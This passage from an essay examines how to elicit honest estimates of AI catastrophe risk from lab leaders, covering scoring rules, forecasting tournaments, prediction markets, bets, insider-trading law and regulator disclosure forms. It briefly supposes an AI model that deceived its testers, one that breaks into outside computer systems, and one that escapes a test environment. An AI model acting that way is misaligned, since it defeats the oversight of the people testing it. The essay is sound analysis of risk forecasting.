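Suppose a lab leader believes the chance of catastrophe is 2% but publicly reports 0.5%, a quarter of that. Under the Brier rule, this raises her expected penalty by only 0.000225, the same as if she had said 48.5% when she believed 50%. The logarithmic rule is stricter with small probabilities and raises it by about 0.013. Under either rule, by her own estimate, she has a 98% chance of getting a better score than if she had reported 2%.

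A grader can multiply every penalty by the same number and keep the rule proper. But if the lower figure is worth $1 million to her because it calms investors, the grader would have to charge about $4.4 billion per Brier point, or $78 million per unit of logarithmic score, to cancel the gain. Even then she would probably understate her estimate a little, because the first small understatement barely raises the expected penalty under either rule, while each step down may please her audience as much as the last.

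### Nobody can grade a forecast of extinction

If humanity dies out, there will be no grader. A leader can only ever receive a score for an extinction forecast in a world where extinction didn't happen, and there her Brier penalty is simply *p*². She minimises it by saying 0%, whether she believes 0.1% or 50%. A rule that is proper for every other question therefore rewards the same answer from everyone on this one. (Bets on extinction have a similar defect.)

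Forecasts of smaller catastrophes can be scored, but scoring them can take years. If a leader forecasts whether AI will cause a million deaths by 2040, and it doesn't, the forecast can't be scored until 2040. The leader may have retired by then, and a low forecast will have looked good every year until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

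The simplest way around this is to grade leaders on *near-term indicators*, events that seem related to catastrophe and will either happen or not within a year or two. Several lab leaders have already predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but these predictions usually lack a probability and a test for deciding whether they came true. OpenAI came closer to a graded forecast with GPT-4. Before it finished training the model, it recorded a prediction of how well GPT-4 would do on part of a coding test, and in 2023 it published the prediction alongside the result. But OpenAI graded itself, and no regulator would hold a predicted coding score against it.

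A leader can also influence many of the indicators she would forecast. If she says there is a 5% chance that her company's model will break into an outside computer system this year, she can improve her score by spending more on containment, but also by failing to report an incident. So an outside grader needs access to the incident records.

Scoring near-term forecasts also relies on the assumption that people who forecast next year's events well are better at estimating the risk of catastrophe. Researchers have begun to test this in one large tournament.

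### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier geopolitical forecasting contests. They forecast alone at first, then discussed the questions in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. The 172 questions ranged from short-run energy prices to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

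According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other after four months, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. Herding or persuasion would have brought the groups together, so this is some evidence against both. It is also a bad sign for the hope that lab leaders will settle their differences by exchanging reasons.

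The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* grades the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers the organisers knew by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

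| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If a grader treats the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, an expert who said 8.6% gets a Brier penalty of 0.84 and a superforecaster who said 2.3% gets one of 0.95. The logarithmic rule separates them more clearly, with penalties of 2.5 and 3.8.

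These four results do not establish that the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust. The results are hardly independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all of them. The experts also overestimated progress elsewhere. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither experts nor superforecasters, taken individually, beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

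The test most relevant to lab leaders compared participants' short-run accuracy with their long-run estimates. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried as the rest. With only 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, the scores may be too noisy to reveal a modest link. Another batch of questions will resolve in 2030 and provide more evidence. For now, a lab leader's good record on near-term questions isn't enough to settle whose extinction estimate to believe.

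### Linking indicators to catastrophe

With *conditional forecasts*, leaders state in advance how much an indicator should change their minds. A leader might give a 50% chance that some AI system will run a large cyberattack without human help by 2028. She might then put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't, which implies an overall risk of 8%. In 2028, the grader can score the 50%, and if the attack has happened, everyone can see that her estimate should have risen to about 15%. She would have to explain herself if she still said 8%. But no one can score the 15%, so she could understate it without hurting her score.

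The indicator also has to be one that would change people's catastrophe estimates. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants, all domain experts, put it at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected one of the best of these questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point. If that result is typical, people can watch the same indicators for years and still disagree about catastrophe for reasons unrelated to those indicators.

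Narrower risks are more promising. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this until after 2030, but tests suggested that an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025. The experts' own answers therefore implied that the risk had already risen fivefold.

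Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which a forecaster may associate with more deaths because governments impose them when an epidemic is bad. A lab leader might likewise give a higher chance of catastrophe if governments restrict AI releases, even though she believes restrictions reduce the danger. A collector who wants to know a policy's effect should ask her to suppose that a government adopts it immediately, with everything else unchanged.

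### Weighting experts by what they get right

Roger Cooke's method, which risk analysts have applied to nuclear reactors and volcanoes, tests experts on questions whose answers the collector knows but they don't. Each expert gives a low, middle and high value for every quantity. She sets the low and high values so that she thinks there is a 5% chance the truth is below the range and a 5% chance it is above. The analyst then calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do no better than she did. He multiplies that probability by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, and weights her answers to the real questions in proportion to the result.

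The method heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose that two leaders each answer ten test questions. Nine of the true values fall within the first leader's ranges, four below her middle value and five above it, and the tenth falls below her low value. Her calibration score is about 0.7. Only two fall within the second leader's ranges, with four below her low values and four above her high ones, and her score is about 0.000005. Her opinion on the real question will get almost no weight, however narrow her ranges are.

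Test questions about past quantities can be scored without waiting for a catastrophe, which is a large advantage, and they might expose a confident founder who knows less than he thinks. But the collector must choose questions that resemble the real one, and no past quantity closely resembles the chance of extinction. Questions about chip shipments or last quarter's security incidents would reward knowledge of the industry, and the Persuasion Tournament gives little reason to think that this sort of accuracy carries over to estimates of extinction risk.

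Cooke's method also doesn't remove the incentive to shade estimates. A leader's weight depends only on her answers to the test questions, so she can answer them honestly, earn a large weight, and then pull the group's catastrophe estimate towards the figure that suits her company. In a panel of six, one or two people may hold nearly all the weight, and if the collector reveals the weights, the combined estimate will no longer be anonymous.

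### Rewarding a match with another group

*Reciprocal scoring* is a way to score forecasts when there is no answer to check them against. The organiser divides forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to think hard and report honestly, her best guess about their median may also be her best guess about the truth.

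Karger and colleagues admit that other outcomes are possible. They imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if all of them give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero without thinking, repeat 100 million from a quick search, or do serious work and arrive at 500 million. Each outcome is stable, because no forecaster gains by changing her answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and those who do it expect to reach the same answer, only the third outcome is stable. Lab leaders could also match one another by repeating a familiar figure, since they all know that the figures in circulation are around 10–20%.

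In the online experiment, a third group of participants tried to match a panel of superforecasters. They were as accurate as the Brier-scored group on the main measure and slightly less accurate on a second measure, which used their full range of forecasts. Both groups beat the control group. But the questions had real answers and the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so the forecasts that participants tried to match were tied to the truth. On an extinction question, neither the participants' nor the superforecasters' forecasts would be tied to the truth in this way.

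Without one, the method can recreate the herding it should prevent. In the earlier example, public information points to a 10% risk, a leader's private evidence points to 30% and her honest estimate is 20%. Because she thinks the true risk is 20%, she expects the other group's private evidence to point to 20% on average. She also expects them to give it the same weight as the public 10%. Their honest reports should therefore average about 15%, so she reports 15%. If they reason the same way about her, everyone's reports move towards 10%, as in the theory of shading, but here the organiser's payments reward the shift.

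Karger and colleagues' model avoids the slide by assuming that forecasters share no initial view of the answer. Their paper discusses private information separately and suggests large teams as the remedy. If each member of a rival team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it, so a forecaster can safely use it. With a rival team of three lab leaders, that chance rises to 73%. A leader who alone knows that her unreleased model deceived its testers would score better by leaving that out of her answer. Leaders could also telephone each other to coordinate their answers. The organiser can discourage this by keeping teams anonymous, but anonymity would be hard to maintain among six people who have known one another for years.

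The Persuasion Tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth at this task put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the less worried people understood their opponents' arguments best, but the pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate who made that assumption would have predicted the others badly, even if she had excellent reasons for her estimate.

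### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. One part of the score rewards an accurate prediction. The other part depends on the respondent's own answer, and is the logarithm of the ratio between that answer's actual share of responses and its average predicted share.

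Suppose the collector asks six leaders whether the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. They predict on average that 30% will say yes, but half do. Each yes earns ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51, and each no earns ln(0.5/0.7), or about −0.34. The method relies on people taking their own beliefs as a sign that others may share them. A leader who believes the risk is above 10% then expects yes to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects to score higher by answering truthfully.

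This method resists herding better than reciprocal scoring does, because people earn nothing for giving a popular answer if everyone expected it to be popular. Frank and colleagues found in 2017 that the method made people more honest in online surveys. But Prelec's proof assumes a large group with the same background beliefs. Among six leaders, one changed answer shifts the actual share by 17 percentage points. The reward also shrinks as views become better known. If the leaders had predicted 45% instead of 30%, the difference between the scores for yes and no would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.20, which gives a leader little reason to risk their reputation.

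### A panel that forecasts AI every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which comes closer than the 2022 tournament to a standing system of scored forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three monthly surveys. In at least one of them, 339 experts gave complete answers: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts who complete every survey earn $2,000 a year. The organisers also award prizes for accuracy, measured with proper scoring rules, and for well-argued reasons.

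Twenty of the industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. But lab staff were less likely to respond than others: they were 18% of the people invited and only 8% of those who answered the first wave. The organisers gave them extra weight to compensate, which helps only if those who answered think like those who didn't. The organisers sought key technical staff from the labs, so the panel is better evidence of what engineers think than of what chief executives think. Several panellists also skip questions on which they have inside information, which is scrupulous but removes some of the knowledge that makes lab insiders worth asking.

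The ninth wave, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. One question defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

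| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by more than twelve for 2030. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that, or 10 percentage points, to AI. That 10% is close to the lower end of Amodei's 10–25%, though he was answering a different question and did not assume rapid progress.

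Scoring also gives experts the least incentive to be accurate in these forecasts. An expert who believed 0.08% and wrote 0% would expect to lose less than a millionth of a Brier point. The panel's other questions are easier to grade. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% from the median superforecaster and 35% from the public. If such an event does happen, experts gave even odds that it would come by 2035. They expected the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Within a few years, researchers will be able to use the FBI's figures to see whose forecasts were closer.

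A precisely worded question can exclude events very close to the one it describes. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The organisers did not count this because the models had already been released, so forecasters who correctly expected governments to step in soon have so far received no credit for it.

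In the first wave, the organisers asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid was 23%, which the organisers reported as a 23% chance of a rapid-progress world. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that someone who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" may see no chance that most of them will. The post also notes that people may answer more truthfully when asked what others will say than when they speak for themselves.

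### When a score becomes a ranking

A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe only if they care about the expected score itself. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can make extreme forecasts worthwhile, as in the winner-take-all contest that Ottaviani and Sørensen described. Newspapers that ranked lab leaders by score would create such a contest even without a prize.

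Suppose six leaders forecast 20 unrelated disasters, and all of them believe that each disaster has a 2% chance of happening. Five report 2%, but the sixth reports 0.5% every time. If none of the disasters happens, which has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰), she ranks as the most accurate forecaster in the industry for a year or so. If even one happens, she comes last, and her expected score is worse than her rivals'. A leader who wants attention for foresight might instead overstate the probability of one disaster that would make her famous if it happened.

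The grader can reduce this temptation by paying each leader under a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the others' scores, and by publishing results only after many questions have resolved. It also helps to report how often events happened when the leaders as a group gave them a 2% or 10% chance, because a group result doesn't rank one leader above another. It would take several hundred forecasts to tell whether events given a 2% chance happen about 2% of the time, so each member of a six-person panel would need to answer dozens of questions for the result to be useful.

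## Money at stake: prediction markets and bets

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a lab leader who trades risks money instead of a poor score. If a contract pays $1, someone who believes the event has a 20% chance values it at 20 cents and expects to profit by buying for less or selling for more. As many such people trade, the price moves towards a balance of their beliefs, so observers read a price of 12 cents as a 12% chance.

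The reading is approximate, since richer and bolder traders influence the price more, but markets have a good record on ordinary questions. Collins, in *Prediction markets*, cites a 2008 study in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, run by a university, beat professional polls of US presidential elections 74% of the time. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2026), which regulates US futures and similar contracts, says its staff limit how much each Iowa trader can risk. Small stakes can evidently produce good forecasts, at least when traders have little else to gain from the price.

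A market could weaken reputational herding by letting leaders profit from disagreeing. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe occurs trades at 10 cents because everyone wants to sound sensible. A leader who believes the probability is 20% can buy 100,000 contracts for $10,000 and expect to receive $20,000. The further the others have moved from their real beliefs, the more she can make by disagreeing. Informational herding is harder to correct this way, because a trader who trusts the current price too much will see no reason to trade against it.

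### Why a contract on extinction fails

Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if she wins, so the price she should pay depends on how much the money would be worth to her afterward as well as on how likely she thinks extinction is. More generally, let *q* be her probability of a catastrophe and *s* the value to her of a dollar after it, relative to a dollar today. Ignoring interest, she should pay at most *q* × *s* dollars for a contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens.

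For extinction, *s* is zero, so she should pay nothing whether she believes 1% or 90%. If a lesser catastrophe would leave her a one-in-ten chance of living to spend the money, and it would buy as much as before, *s* is 0.1, and with a 20% belief she should pay only 2 cents. The price can also overstate her belief. A disaster that left her alive but poor would make each dollar more valuable to her, so she might pay more than 20 cents, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

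Sellers never have to pay out on extinction, but exchanges commonly hold their deposits until the contract expires. If deposits earn nothing and savings elsewhere earn 4% a year, a seller who thinks extinction is impossible still needs about 18 cents for a five-year contract to break even. Since buyers offer nothing, nobody trades and there is no price to interpret.

### Paying the worried person first

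In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a way round this, which *Betting on bad futures* summarises. The sceptic pays at the start, and the worried person pays back a larger sum only if the world survives.

Suppose a lab leader receives $100 now and owes *R* if the world is still here on the agreed date. If *q* is her estimate of the probability of catastrophe by then, her expected repayment is (1 − *q*)*R*, so she breaks even when *R* = 100/(1 − *q*). Ignoring interest, that is about $111 for an estimate of 10%, $125 for 20% and $200 for 50%. A sceptic who lends her the money and estimates 1% breaks even at about $101, so he and a leader who estimates 20% would both expect to gain from any repayment between $101 and $125. In principle, a collector could ask a leader for the largest *R* she would accept and calculate her estimate from it.

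The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the published terms (Caplan, 2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface by then, so Caplan could win even after a catastrophe that killed most people.

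If interest is ignored, these terms break even at a 50% chance of doom, but Yudkowsky did not present that as his estimate. Caplan had won all his public bets and Yudkowsky had just lost two large ones, so Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit both records by betting on the end of the world. He added that the bet did not "necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years.

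Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the world ended either. Someone who can borrow $100 for thirteen years at 2% above inflation will owe about $129 in today's money if the world survives, and nothing if it doesn't. However certain she is of doom, she has no financial reason to promise $200 for the same $100. She could also spend her savings, which would cost her the same amount in lost interest. The largest *R* she accepts therefore reveals her catastrophe estimate only if she has run out of savings and cheap credit, which is unlikely for a lab leader.

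Default is another difficulty. One commenter thought the value of the bet depended mostly on whether both sides would remember to settle it, and another suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was linked to his devotion to his thesis. A person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for a repayment in 2030. The sceptic could ask her to put the full repayment in escrow, but then she would have less to spend before the end than if she had never bet. A legal claim on her house would work better, since she could still live in it.

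Caplan has since made the same bet with Greg Colbourn, as he describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Less time remained before the deadline, so Colbourn accepted a higher implied interest rate than Yudkowsky had. Neither sum would matter to the head of a large AI company. Larger stakes might not help either, because extra cash is worth little to someone who already has more than she could spend before the world ends.

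### When shares matter more than the bet

A lab leader who holds $1 billion in company shares gains $1 million from a remark that raises the share price by 0.1%. That is more than most people bet on AI. In one of the larger recent bets, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's group wins if US real output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033.

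At those odds, the first group breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%. But even a bet on good news can have a mild form of the problem that ruins bets on extinction, because the winners would collect in a far richer country, where the money might matter less to them. If each dollar were worth half as much to them there, they would need a 33% chance to break even.

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if an AI accident kills at least 1,000 people by the end of 2028, and the price is 10 cents. A lab leader thinks the probability is 20%, but she sells a million contracts under her own name. She receives $100,000 and expects to pay out $200,000. If the sale reassures investors enough to raise her company's share price by 0.1%, her $1 billion stake gains $1 million, and she comes out $900,000 ahead. She would have to sell ten times as many contracts to cancel that gain. Her bet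 therefore suggests that she puts the risk below 10%, when she actually made it to reassure investors.

She might also buy contracts as insurance, because such an accident could wipe out much of her wealth. It can be sensible to pay 25 cents for a contract she expects to return 20 cents if the payout comes when her shares collapse. Her purchase would then overstate her estimate, just as the sale understated it. An observer would need to know her whole portfolio and what she hoped investors would conclude to infer her belief from her trades.

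### Contracts on smaller harms

Unlike a bet on extinction, a contract on a smaller harm could pay its winners, because most traders would survive the event and the exchange could still operate. The panel question about an AI event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage could become such a contract with little rewording. As with scored forecasts, though, a reliable price for this event wouldn't establish the chance of extinction.

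Such markets would probably attract little trading. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, a leading US exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. Outsiders also have good reason to avoid a market where lab leaders trade. If someone who has seen an unreleased model's test results offers to sell a contract at 10 cents, a buyer should worry about what the seller knows. A sponsor can pay for a market maker that always offers a price, but the sponsor will then lose money to the insiders.

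A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. Suppose selling 200,000 contracts would push the price from 10 cents down to 5, at an average sale price of 7.5 cents. If the true chance is 10%, a company that sells them expects to lose only $5,000, and it can then cite a market estimate of 5%. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back up, but few may bother if they have to wait until 2035 for their money.

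Like a scored forecaster, a lab leader could influence the event she had bet on. If she had bought contracts that pay out after an accident, she could profit from leaving a fault unrepaired. The CFTC faced a version of this problem in 2010, when it approved contracts on films' box-office revenue. Traders with large positions who controlled a film's release date or marketing budget had to tell the exchange about their decisions. Studios that traded on their own films had to keep inside information from their traders, and the staff who compiled the revenue figures could not trade at all. Congress banned box-office futures the following month, which left little chance to test these safeguards.

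Anonymous accounts would remove the reward for signalling, since a sale can't reassure investors if they don't know who made it. But a company could use the same anonymity to manipulate the price, and a collector could not tell whether any lab leader had traded. Observers may also work out who is behind an alias. Prosecutors say that a Google engineer traded as "AlphaRaccoon" on Polymarket, another large prediction market. He allegedly removed the name after online observers began to suspect that the account belonged to a Google insider, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the case, *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026).

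From 29 January 2027, US exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. A leader's account on these exchanges could be confidential but not strictly anonymous.

### Markets inside companies

Some companies have run prediction markets for their own staff on questions such as sales, launch dates and demand for new features. These markets had few traders and weak rewards, and some participants had a personal interest in the answer, much as lab leaders would. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic materials producer, which the paper's 2013 version identifies as Koch Industries.

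Despite these handicaps, prices were fairly accurate. They beat expert forecasts at all three firms, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. The clearest flaw was a bias towards optimism at Google. Biases generally shrank over time, and experienced and successful traders tended to bet against them.

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of Google alone, found that new employees had an optimistic bias, which was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. Rising shares can apparently make staff more hopeful about their company's projects, even when the market gives them no reason to impress investors. A lab leader whose fortune depends on her company's shares might have the same bias without knowing it. Employees who sat within a few feet of each other also made similar trades. They could have been sharing useful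 information or copying one another, so a market with private trades doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

These results support using markets for questions that staff understand and that resolve soon. A lab could let employees bet on whether its next model will pass a safety test or escape from a test environment, and compare the market price with management's official forecast. But the price would reveal little about what the chief executive believes, and the chief executive might not welcome the comparison. Accurate forecasts were evidently not enough to keep the markets in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study open. Information Transfer Economics (2015) notes that the economist Robin Hanson has pointed out that the companies discontinued them.

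### US rules on event contracts

A 2010 law lets the CFTC block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said she wanted to prevent markets that let people "profit from devastating events". A market on AI catastrophe sounds much like what she had in mind, but the law does not list AI accidents.

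On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on how it will apply this power. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a contract "involves" a listed activity only if that activity determines how the contract settles. The CFTC must then consider the public interest before it can prohibit the contract. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so no earlier than February 2027. In 2024 the agency proposed banning every contract in the listed categories, but it withdrew that proposal in February 2026.

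Under this test, the wording of a catastrophe contract would matter a great deal. A contract that pays if an AI system's malfunction kills 1,000 people may fall outside the list, while one that pays if terrorists use AI to kill 1,000 people would almost certainly fall within it. Lincoln told the CFTC in 2026 that it should prohibit contracts on specific acts of terrorism but allow those that help people manage real economic risks. AI accidents could pose such a risk to an insurer. Many state authorities are a separate obstacle because they regard event contracts as gambling and are fighting the exchanges in court.

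### Inside information

For a lab leader, insider trading rules are a more serious barrier than the rules on listing contracts. In the first cases, prosecutors have treated it as fraud to trade event contracts on confidential information in breach of a duty to keep it secret.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged the Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential search data to bet on Google's annual list of top searches. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), they argued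 that his bets were gambling rather than financial contracts, that the United States had no authority over an Italian betting from Switzerland on a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google.

The commodities charge depends on whether the bets were *swaps*, a legal category that includes contracts whose payment depends on an event with financial, economic or commercial consequences. The same question arises in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier whom prosecutors accuse of using classified information to bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Prosecutors argue that such contracts "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). A judge set Van Dyke's trial for December (Law360, *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*).

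Sidley considers the swap argument easier to make for Maduro's removal, which could affect oil prices, than for a list of popular searches. By that reasoning, it would be even easier to make for an AI disaster that killed thousands of people. Even if Spagnuolo's defence works for him, it may not work for a lab leader.

Wire fraud is harder to prove. In 2025 a federal appeals court vacated the conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on advance knowledge of what its homepage would feature. The court held that confidential business information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has commercial value to the business. Results that show whether a lab can safely release its next model would probably meet that standard.

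Employers and exchanges can act without waiting for a court. Wired, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, reported that OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, which its policies forbid staff to do for personal gain. Small trades can attract attention too. Kalshi accused a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast of insider trading after he traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success, and his employer then fired him, according to Fortune (2026).

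Other industries have also tightened their rules. Goldman Sachs banned employees from trading on certain prediction markets (Cohen, 2026, *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms*). By November, at least half of the largest US banks were limiting their staff's personal trades, according to Haque (2026) in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) describes a similar restriction at Apple.

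### Whether a lab leader could lawfully bet

A lab leader could probably take a position on a lawfully listed catastrophe contract if her company allowed it and she relied only on public information. But she would struggle to show that she had. Last week's test results would affect whether she thought 10 cents was a fair price, and a profitable trade just before her company disclosed an accident would look like insider trading. A collector wants her to bet because of what she knows, but the trades she could defend most easily would reveal nothing new.

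A private reversed bet would avoid the exchange's rules, but fraud law could still apply if a court treated it as a swap, and gambling laws might apply too. Written permission from her board to use company information would weaken any claim that she had betrayed her employer. But the people trading against her would still know less than she did, and the exchange could still refuse her account. Giving any winnings to charity would remove the personal profit that OpenAI's policy forbids, but also much of the financial incentive meant to outweigh her concern for her reputation.

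## Estimates disclosed to regulators

A lab leader could give her catastrophe estimate to a regulator instead of a journalist or a market, so investors and rivals wouldn't see it. The regulator could ask how she arrived at it, compare it with other labs' estimates and publish only a summary. The regulator could also compel her to answer, which no survey organiser can do.

Reporting to a regulator weakens one cause of shading. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the audience has to infer a forecaster's evidence from her report, but a regulator can demand to see test results. If a leader reports 15% and her company's files support an estimate of 30%, the lower number won't make her look better informed. But some of her evidence isn't in any file, such as her sense of how carefully her staff work under pressure. She also has a stronger commercial reason to give a low number, because a regulator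 can keep her product off the market.

### What a useful form would ask

Suppose a regulator sends the same short form to six companies every year, with the same deadline. As in a sealed elicitation, no company sees another's answers before submitting its own. The form defines the harm, for example an incident in which AI causes at least 1,000 deaths, and sets a fixed horizon, such as the end of 2030. Each company gives a probability range and a single best estimate within it, because a range of 1–50% on its own would be hard to fault but would give the regulator almost no information.

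Each leader also explains which tests, incidents and assumptions her answer depends on, and what would change it. She signs the form to confirm that the estimate is her own judgement, so that she can't later attribute it to her lawyers. The regulator then publishes the number of answers in each of a few broad bands and the main reasons given, without names.

The form could ask separately about the risk from the leader's own company and the risk from all six together. Suppose every leader puts her own company's risk at 1% and the combined risk at 10%. They can't all be right, because if each company's risk is 1%, the combined risk is at most 6%, however closely the risks are linked. Either the leaders are too optimistic about their own companies or too pessimistic about their rivals. The regulator would have found a shared bias without knowing the true risk. Researchers could run the same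 check with a confidential survey, but a regulator could also demand the evidence behind each 1%.

### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its 29 signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, contains the most detailed rules on risk estimates.

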